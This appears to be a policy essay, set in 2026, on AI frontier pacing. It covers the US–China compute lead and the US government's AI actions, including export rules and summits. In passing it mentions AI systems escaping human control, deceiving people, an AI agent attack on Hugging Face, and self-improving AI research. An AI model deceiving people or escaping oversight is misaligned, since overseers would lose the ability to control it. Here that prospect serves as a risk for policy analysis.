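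These dates don't fit together well. Amodei feared a catastrophic swarm of agents within a year, but the wider lead that would help negotiations might take up to five years. Until then, American companies could use only the lead they already had. If that lead was shorter than the year or two he wanted, they would need China's agreement much sooner or have to accept more risk than he considered wise.

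### What changed between the essays

Amodei doesn't seem to have given authoritarian capture less weight. He was still unwilling to let China take the lead and still wanted strict export controls. His rule for slowing down also resembles the one in his January essay, where he suggested using time gained through export controls to build AI more carefully, but by September he wanted companies to start using that time.

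Amodei had changed his mind about the value of extra time. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because AI was too weak to act coherently in the world, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compared studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Models in 2026 could do all these things, so researchers could learn from what went wrong. Faster progress also made it harder for safety work to keep up unless developers deliberately slowed down.

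A version of the invented example from the first section shows how this can change a recommendation without any change in values. Suppose racing carries a 30% risk of losing control and a 5% risk of authoritarian domination, for a total of 35 if the two outcomes are equally bad. If the leader slows down only enough to use up its lead, the risk of domination rises to 10%. Racing is still better if the extra time reduces the risk of losing control only to 28%, because the total is then 38. If the extra time reduces that risk to 15%, the total is 25 and slowing down is better.

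The attack on Hugging Face may have affected Amodei's view of both the danger and the value of having more time. It was a real failure to learn from, and it suggested that more capable agents could do serious damage before companies had fixed the problem. He names the attack and the acceleration of research as the two things that convinced him, but doesn't say whether either would have been enough alone.

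### Agreement on the easiest step

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman's promise to admit evaluators is much easier to make than a promise to delay a model while competitors continue.

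Amodei needed help from both the American and Chinese governments, but neither welcomed the essay. President Trump rejected a slowdown. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. The newspaper had an obvious interest in saying so, but it had identified a real difficulty, since Amodei was asking China to help control a dangerous technology while asking the United States to keep China behind in it. China might accept limits on both countries, but it has less reason to accept an arrangement designed to preserve an American lead.

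The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that rules for a danger this large must also apply outside any one coalition. It recommends a United Nations process on verification before the next major advance in AI, and says the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks should help set the standards. This would answer part of China's complaint. But a process involving so many governments would probably be slow, and Amodei was worried about the next 12 months.

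### Does the plan still assume obedient AI?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he sees a contradiction in the September essay, similar to the problem Tegmark found in 2024. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but Bauschard says that when Amodei discusses China, he treats AI as an obedient tool of the state that owns it.

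This criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei has considered both possibilities. He says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of what they build, and that China could dominate other countries if they kept control. But American companies face the same two possibilities, and staying ahead of China helps only if they can control what they build. Unlike the 2024 coalition plan, his new plan at least provides time to work on control.

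Bauschard also thinks Amodei is too vague about what China would lead in, since having the best model doesn't by itself bring military power. An overwhelming American lead might push China to act against Taiwan or the American AI industry before that lead became permanent, so the plan to widen the lead could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent.

### Objections to any slowdown

Some critics object that pacing would give China the advantage, although Amodei's limit on how far to slow down is meant to prevent this. Staying within that limit requires knowing how far ahead the leader is. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. Embedded evaluators could help compare unreleased American models, but they would have no access to Chinese ones.

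Delay would also postpone AI's benefits, and Amodei takes that loss seriously. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, delaying them by a year would lead to many deaths. He still argues for pacing because he thinks an uncontrolled AI could do even more damage.

Others doubt his motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the competition and preparing to go public. If all companies slowed down together, the leader could keep its position more easily. In 2025, before the essay appeared, David Sacks, then Trump's main adviser on AI, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it used safety fears to obtain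 rules that would benefit it (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*).

Even if the danger is real, Anthropic's interests are a good reason not to leave the company in charge of the response. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing can report that a company has broken its promises, but can't make the company keep them.

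### From promises to law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) moved closer to this criticism by proposing legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI research from becoming fully self-improving, and slow the frontier more generally. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily.

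Amodei still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He also thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

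Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project called the essay a step in the right direction. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the extra time would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei says little about international coordination in the second essay, and Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a slowdown in the US alone would probably be enough.

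Lifland thinks the pause his group wants would gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. That fallback is close to Amodei's plan, but Lifland would try a pause first.

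## Can the United States slow down and keep its lead?

Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only by as much as they were ahead. If the American lead is a few months of research, there is little room to slow down. In October, the research organisation Forethought published *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), which argues that the most important lead is in compute, where the United States has about nine times as much as China. The paper takes the safety case for pacing as given and concludes that the United States can pace without giving up too much in its rivalry with China.

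### From nine times the compute to twice the speed

No single company controls a country's compute, so Parrack compares individual laboratories. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, so it can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. But some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, provided both laboratories have equally capable AI. This is roughly what would happen if research speed grew with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.87.

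The American laboratory could use this advantage to slow down. It would need only 1/3.5, or 29%, of its research compute to match its rival's speed, and could use the other 71% for safety, security or serving customers. If it instead used 57% for research, it would have twice its rival's research compute and be about 1.4 times as fast, so its lead would still grow.

Parrack makes a separate argument about the chips that run finished AI systems. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, China has half a unit left to run its systems and the United States has 8.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American companies each used half a unit to duplicate the same research, the United States would have seven units left and the ratio would be 14 to 1.

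Even if Chinese models became equally good, the United States could run far more AI workers than China, including several defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. This advantage is reassuring only if chips are what limits a country's use of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of putting weaker AI into robots, drones and missile systems while smarter American AI answers questions in data centres.

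Parrack also suggests that pacing may not slow AI development at all, because accidents cause delays too. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. But if a steadier pace proved as fast as racing, it would prevent accidents without giving anyone the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

### Where the margin could disappear

The American laboratory's ability to match its rival doesn't depend on the figure of 1.9, which is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how well AI research parallelises. Two laboratories with equally good AI and equal research compute should progress at the same speed, however badly research parallelises. The figure matters once the Chinese laboratory gets help from elsewhere, for example by copying American methods, which the table assumes makes it 40% faster.

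| How research speed grows | Speed advantage from 3.5 times the compute | Compute needed to match a rival that doesn't copy | Compute needed to match a rival that copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to the power 0.3 | 1.5 times | 29% | 88% |
| Square root of compute | 1.9 times | 29% | 56% |
| In proportion to compute | 3.5 times | 29% | 40% |

If research parallelises badly, copying leaves the United States almost no room to slow down. Under the square-root rule, the American laboratory could not slow down at all without losing its lead once copying made its rival about 1.9 times as fast.

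The advantage may grow as AI takes over more of the research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula for research progress that multiplies labour to the power 0.55 by research compute to the power 0.45. With equal labour, 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.8 times as fast. If AI did all the work, the extra chips would supply labour as well as run experiments, and research would be 3.5 times as fast under the same formula.

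The compute ratio is uncertain too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The first estimate covers whole countries and the second covers leading laboratories, but the IFP figure is still more than four times Parrack's 3.5.

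The difference matters for actual proposals. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish audited accounts of their compute use and devote no more than 15% of their compute to making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company without the cap uses 64% of its compute this way. If a Chinese laboratory did the same, a capped American laboratory with 3.5 times its total compute would have 82% as much compute for research. On the square-root rule, the American laboratory would work at about 91% of the Chinese speed, losing roughly a month of its lead each year. With 16 times the total compute, it would still have almost four times as much research compute as the Chinese laboratory.

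China could also pool its compute. If four Chinese laboratories of equal size merged, they would have more compute than an American laboratory with 3.5 times as much as each of them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues against comparing national totals for this reason, since China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. This becomes harder as training runs grow, and CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if trends continue. American companies could pool their compute too, but a merger would concentrate power, which is also what worries critics of a government project.

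### How many months ahead?

Most estimates put American models six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one index, which can show how long ago an American model reached the best Chinese model's current score. By this method, Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, while China's Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 145 that November. Because most leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, this gap also largely reflects how far open models lag behind closed ones.

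According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and concluded that every month counted. Dan Wang gives the same range in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief claims the lead has fallen from more than a year to two or three months, but gives no source.

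A single impressive result can make the lead look smaller than it is. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in code, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified the results, and Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* cautions that CyberGym is only one measure of hacking skill. But a country that is half a year behind overall can still have an AI that does serious damage. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

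Comparing release dates also understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the lead. Predictions that China would soon catch up have been wrong before. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim expected in 2025 that Chinese models would match American ones that year, though he argued that America's advantage in total compute would matter more.

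A lead in compute isn't directly comparable with these figures. If the supply of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, a country with a ninth of the leader's compute needs about 22 months to reach the leader's present level. In this sense, Parrack can call the compute lead "multiyear" even though the models are only months apart.

### A rival that follows closely

IFP estimates that 16 times the compute should put American laboratories about 13 months ahead, and that distillation lets Chinese companies close about half of that gap. ChinaTalk suspects that copying as a whole closes slightly more of it, since Chinese companies can also adopt proven techniques and wait for expensive training data to become cheap.

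If the gap stays near seven months, Chinese models must be improving as fast as American ones, with copying making up for the whole difference in research speed. If an American laboratory followed the plan to reduce its research compute to China's level, it would give up its speed advantage while its rival continued to copy, and its lead would shrink.

But the follower would have less to copy as it got closer, and ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' compute would erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up some compute slows progress less than one might expect. If more compute and better algorithms together multiply effective compute tenfold a year, as in Cotra's example, halving the compute for a training run sets a laboratory back by less than four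 months.

If American laboratories kept finished models private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the real gap might widen. But delaying releases wouldn't slow research inside the laboratories, so it would do little about an intelligence explosion there.

Companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have reduced the data available to distillers by 90–99%, partly by hiding its models' full reasoning. But the models' code and actions often remain visible, and ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies have copied most in coding, the skill that matters most for automated AI research.

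Theft of a model's weights could close the gap between American and Chinese models overnight, though not the gap in compute. Parrack cites this risk as a reason for pacing, because laboratories need time to improve their security.

### Will the chips stay scarce?

All these calculations treat the compute ratio as fixed. If Chinese compute grew 3.5-fold relative to American compute, the laboratories in Parrack's comparison would have equal compute, but the United States would still have about 2.6 times as much as China in total.

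Large numbers of chips have evaded export controls before. According to Heim, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. Together they had about as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100s, far more than estimates of smuggling at the time. City Journal reports that the American agency responsible for export controls had only 12 control officers abroad, two of them for China.

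Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models. That month the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict such rentals. If the nine-to-one ratio includes rented chips, ending all rentals would raise it to about 11 to 1. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI.

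China's chip industry limits how long the United States could rely on its advantage. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China's main chipmaker, SMIC, will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. China might make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of American sanctions is mediocre, or in the late 2030s if it is strong. A slowdown of a year or two would probably end before then, but one that lasted until 2040, as in the group's Plan A, would probably outlast the advantage. This is another reason that plan needs China's agreement.

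China's large electricity supply helps it less while chips are scarce. Better algorithms wouldn't necessarily help it catch up. Epoch AI points out that an improvement that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged, so China would need improvements that help laboratories with few chips much more than those with many.

### Setting thresholds first

Parrack assumes that pacing is a good idea and asks whether the United States can do it and keep its lead. In August 2026, IFP was unsure whether pacing was needed. It found good evidence that AI was taking over more AI research, but less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or what dangers it would bring. Anthropic's tests suggested that its models had begun to improve faster, while Epoch's independent tests didn't yet show an acceleration.

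IFP therefore proposes deciding in advance what would justify a slowdown. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. Crossing a threshold wouldn't automatically trigger restrictions, but officials would consider encouraging companies to move chips and staff to other work, such as making AI safer, protecting society against its misuse or bringing existing AI to more people. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would consult companies and outside evaluators and write the guidelines, which would cover how much human oversight automated research needs and how companies could move resources without going out of business.

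IFP said in August that the automation of AI research didn't yet justify carrying out such a plan. It recommended 23 preparatory measures, chosen to be worthwhile even if the danger never appeared. They include an annual budget of at least $84 million for the centre, better ways to verify how companies use their chips, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that even then they weren't certain pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly.

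Conditional rules let people who disagree about the future agree on a plan. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion is possible can accept a threshold that they expect nobody to cross. But the rules could take effect too late. IFP itself warns that an acceleration could come quickly and with little notice, while most of the relevant information stays inside the companies. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If research were moving ten times faster than before, those 11 weeks would bring more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. Thresholds would have to be low enough to leave time for checking, but lower thresholds make an unnecessary slowdown more likely.

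### Speeding up again

Parrack considers whether the United States might slow down too much and accidentally let China pull ahead. Spare compute offers some protection. If an American laboratory fell three months behind and then returned to full speed, at 1.9 times its rival's pace, it would gain 0.9 months on its rival each month and catch up in a little over three months.

That calculation assumes both countries have equally capable AI. If China's lead gave it better AI researchers, and they doubled its research speed, 1.9 times the old pace would no longer be enough. The United States could then fall further behind despite having more chips. Using up part of a lead before an intelligence explosion is therefore much safer than falling behind during one.

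Returning to full speed might also take longer than slowing down did. A company that had moved most of its chips to serving customers would have contracts to honour, and Congress might have to change a law that limited research. The danger may still be real when China catches up, and politicians would then have less time to choose between the same two risks.

The United States would also have to notice if it was losing its lead. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to put more effort into gathering information on Chinese laboratories, their executives and their computer systems. Without this information, a company told to use twice as much research compute as its Chinese rival wouldn't know how much to use.

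## Does official United States policy rest on superintelligence?

Whether the United States races or slows down depends partly on how seriously its government takes superintelligence. Since 2024 two presidents have promised that America will lead in AI, and Donald Trump often describes the competition with China as a race. But neither president's main policy documents contain Aschenbrenner's central claim that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest. The Trump administration also agreed to sell China advanced chips, which it probably wouldn't have done if it believed that claim.

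The administration's language has been harder to interpret since September 2026, when Trump started calling all AI "super intelligence". The table therefore separates the administration's words from its actions. A government can easily talk about a race, so its actions are better evidence of what it believes.

| Document or announcement | Mention of AGI or superintelligence | Claim that arriving first is decisive | Main action |
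|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's national security memorandum, October 2024 | No | No | Voluntary tests of new models |
| Trump's first AI order, January 2025 | No | No | Review of Biden's AI policies |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No | No | Support for data centres, exports and open models |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | No | No | AI for research at national laboratories |
| Order on model testing, June 2026 | No | No | Voluntary tests of hacking ability |
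| Renaming order, September 2026 | Only as a name for AI | No | New official vocabulary |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Only as a name for AI | Nearly | A report within 120 days |

### Dominance without superintelligence

President Biden signed his memorandum a month before the congressional commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project. He warned that if the government didn't act with "responsible speed", it risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". This is a much weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's, because a country can recover lost ground. But Biden did prepare for something like an intelligence explosion by telling the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to check whether new models could "automate development and deployment of other models" with dangerous abilities. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, said the government had to prepare for a wide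 range of outcomes because opinions about AI's future differed so much.

In Biden's last week in office, his government went further to protect the American lead. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, capped the number of chips many countries could get, and controlled the export of advanced model weights. In May 2025, shortly before companies were due to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

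Three days after returning to office, Trump made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan published that July, gave dominance a more ordinary meaning than a decisive strategic advantage. It said that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". On this view, a country could be second to build a powerful new model and still win if the rest of the world used its chips and software.

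The plan's recommendations fit this goal. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists fewer regulations, more data centres, American chip factories and support for open-source AI. Encouraging American companies to publish model weights is hard to reconcile with a race for a decisive advantage. The officials who wrote the plan also recommended research into how models work internally and tests for national security risks, so they didn't assume that AI was harmless.

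In November 2025 Trump made the same comparison as the commission when he launched the Genesis Mission, calling for "a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" in an order reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. He told the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, train AI models for particular sciences, and build agents that could test hypotheses and automate research, but he didn't order anyone to build AGI. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials.

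Unlike the original Manhattan Project, which had one secret goal and a vast budget, the Genesis Mission has at least 20 goals, includes universities and companies, and depends on whatever money Congress provides. One of its fields is semiconductors, so the mission might eventually help AI improve AI, but Trump didn't give that as a reason for the mission.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order Trump signed in June, is mainly about hacking. He gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to GigaLaw's *Trump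 Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. Trump specified that this part of the order didn't authorise mandatory licences for new models. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents it as a way to ensure that the country "continues to dominate globally".

These tests could miss an intelligence explosion. If a laboratory used its best system for its own AI research and didn't plan to share it, the 30-day period would never begin. Biden had also asked testers to look for models that could automate AI development, while Trump's order covers only cyber abilities. June 2026 was a strange time to narrow the tests, because AI was doing much more AI research than in 2024. The order doesn't prevent other government testers from looking for models that could automate AI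 development.

### Selling chips to a rival

David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, rejected the fear of a sudden intelligence explosion. In August 2025 he wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that people had predicted the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, but the best models still performed about equally well. Their similar performance was good evidence that no explosion had begun, but weaker evidence that none would, as METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest.

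Sacks still wanted to beat China, which shows that an official can believe in an urgent AI race without expecting superintelligence to decide it.

The administration's decisions on chips fit this view. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within American limits on sales to China. The government blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, with the government taking 25%. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) notes that the following month officials stopped presuming they would refuse licences for such chips and began to consider each application separately.

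Selling chips to China can make sense in a long contest. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips, Huawei has fewer customers, and China may take longer to build its own chip industry. But those benefits would take years, while Chinese laboratories could use the chips immediately. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2028 would worry more about how much compute those laboratories had in 2027 than about Huawei's sales in 2032. The sales are therefore good evidence that the officials who approved them weren't planning around a short timeline.

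China bought few H200 chips. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is some evidence against the claim that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence, since a government doing so would presumably want every good chip it could get. But Chinese companies could still rent better chips in other countries, which made the H200 less attractive.

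### A new name for all AI

In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order signed on 29 September, Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. He argued that today's systems go far beyond what people had in mind when they coined the old term. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the full text, which for now gives "super intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in American law.

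That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains. It is so broad that a program that recommends films counts as "super intelligence". Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition reflecting the abilities praised in the order. Those are mostly abilities to help people create and discover things, so even a new definition might have little to do with AI that far surpasses people.

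Trump seems to have mainly wanted to improve AI's image. Hindustan Times cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump told reporters that the term "artificial intelligence" was "like fake news".

The new name has caused confusion. After Trump said in November that he and Xi Jinping had "talked about SI", BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that they had discussed superintelligence. Trump may only have meant AI. The two terms sound the same, so an official who says America must be first in "super intelligence" might be repeating Aschenbrenner's argument or just using the approved term for AI.

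### A promise and a task force

On the day of the renaming order, leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on the companies' models, with cyberattacks among the main concerns. The accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force. The outside reviews resemble the first step in Amodei's pacing essay, published two weeks earlier, but Trump has ruled out the federal regulation that could make such promises binding.

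Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials to coordinate the government's work on AI and "ensure that America continues to lead the World". Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend how the government should respond. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that they will examine how people report AI-related hacks and other incidents.

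Clayton has come close to claiming that arriving first is decisive. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", because it would increase other risks, particularly from America's adversaries, and that being first would help the United States deal with those risks. His argument resembles Aschenbrenner's case for a lead large enough to leave time for safety work. But Clayton didn't say that the country in second place could never catch up, or what the United States had to be the first to build.

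He has described AI more cautiously as "both an opportunity and a threat", and said "you better get your arms around it" (Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*). A report could help with that, but Trump's announcement did not list any powers for the Force over the companies. None of the Force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models.

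### Three meetings with Xi

Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026. After the May meeting in Beijing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. He said they needed to "improve the governance of AI" together, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the same summit as a success for workers, farmers and industry.

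In July the United States and China planned their first talks specifically about AI since Trump's return to office. The agenda would include the dangers of advanced models and the tensions caused by competition, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chinese commentators claimed that the Americans wanted talks because they feared China was winning. Asia Times (2026) reports that the commentators pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries.

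At the September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. For example, if an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power station, officials could use the AI channel to warn China before it treated the break-in as an attack. But the channel wouldn't limit what either country built.

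The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China still called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, and Chinese officials said they valued Washington's use of the new term, which falls short of adopting it. Three days after the summit, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

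Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, China, in November. Hours before their talks, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah). In the same speech, he called AI the greatest technological change since the Industrial Revolution (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*). After the meeting, he told NBC that he and Xi both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", though they "didn't get into the definition".

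These statements don't necessarily contradict each other. Trump could oppose an international regulator and still exchange a few promises with Xi. Bessent described one such promise, that a human would always take part in decisions to launch major military operations. That goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither Bessent nor Trump explained how one country could check that the other was keeping its word.

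Xi emphasised control more than Trump did. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning that regulation could hold back innovation with Xi's call to keep the technology under human control. That summer Xi had also asked for more laws, monitoring and early warning systems. China can support rules more easily while it is behind, because international limits would also bind the country that is ahead. Even so, Xi's words were consistent with the warning about an intelligence explosion that the party journal Qiushi published three days before the meeting.

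The agreements resemble the first steps in MIRI's treaty proposal, such as secure communication channels, but do not include the binding limits that were supposed to follow. The agreements would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, since ordinary AI can already hack computers and help choose military targets. The talks are therefore little evidence of whether either leader expects superintelligence.

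### Limits on rented chips

On 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a new American rule on rented chips took effect. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the most advanced American chips, but the existing rules hadn't clearly barred them from renting those chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

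Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms restrictions. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owners later rent them to Chinese customers.

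The limit mainly affects large training runs. Under the assumptions behind MIRI's draft treaty, 750 H100s would need about a year to match the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Both choices suggest that officials were more worried about advanced AI than about Chinese business in general. But the limit applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a company might still rent several separate clusters. These are bad for training one large model but good enough for running many AI agents, including agents that do research.

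The government can have good reasons for such a rule without expecting superintelligence. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks. The rule also came days after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The Vanguard USA reports that the alleged spy had links to an Nvidia customer.

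The Commerce Department agency that issued the rule announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and ordered its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this unusual statement as a sign of a split within the government. The agency had previously advised that its rules didn't cover renting computing power, and had supported a bill to give it more authority. The agency now argues that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Companies could use the earlier advice to challenge the rule in court.

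### Which explanation fits best?

The record fits a race for markets and military strength better than a race to superintelligence. Officials who wanted American companies to dominate the world's AI business would remove regulations, build data centres and promote exports, as Trump's officials have done. They would also want AI for weapons and computer security. None of this requires AI to surpass people at nearly everything. The H200 sales fit a race for markets especially well, since Lutnick openly defended chip sales as a way to keep Chinese customers.

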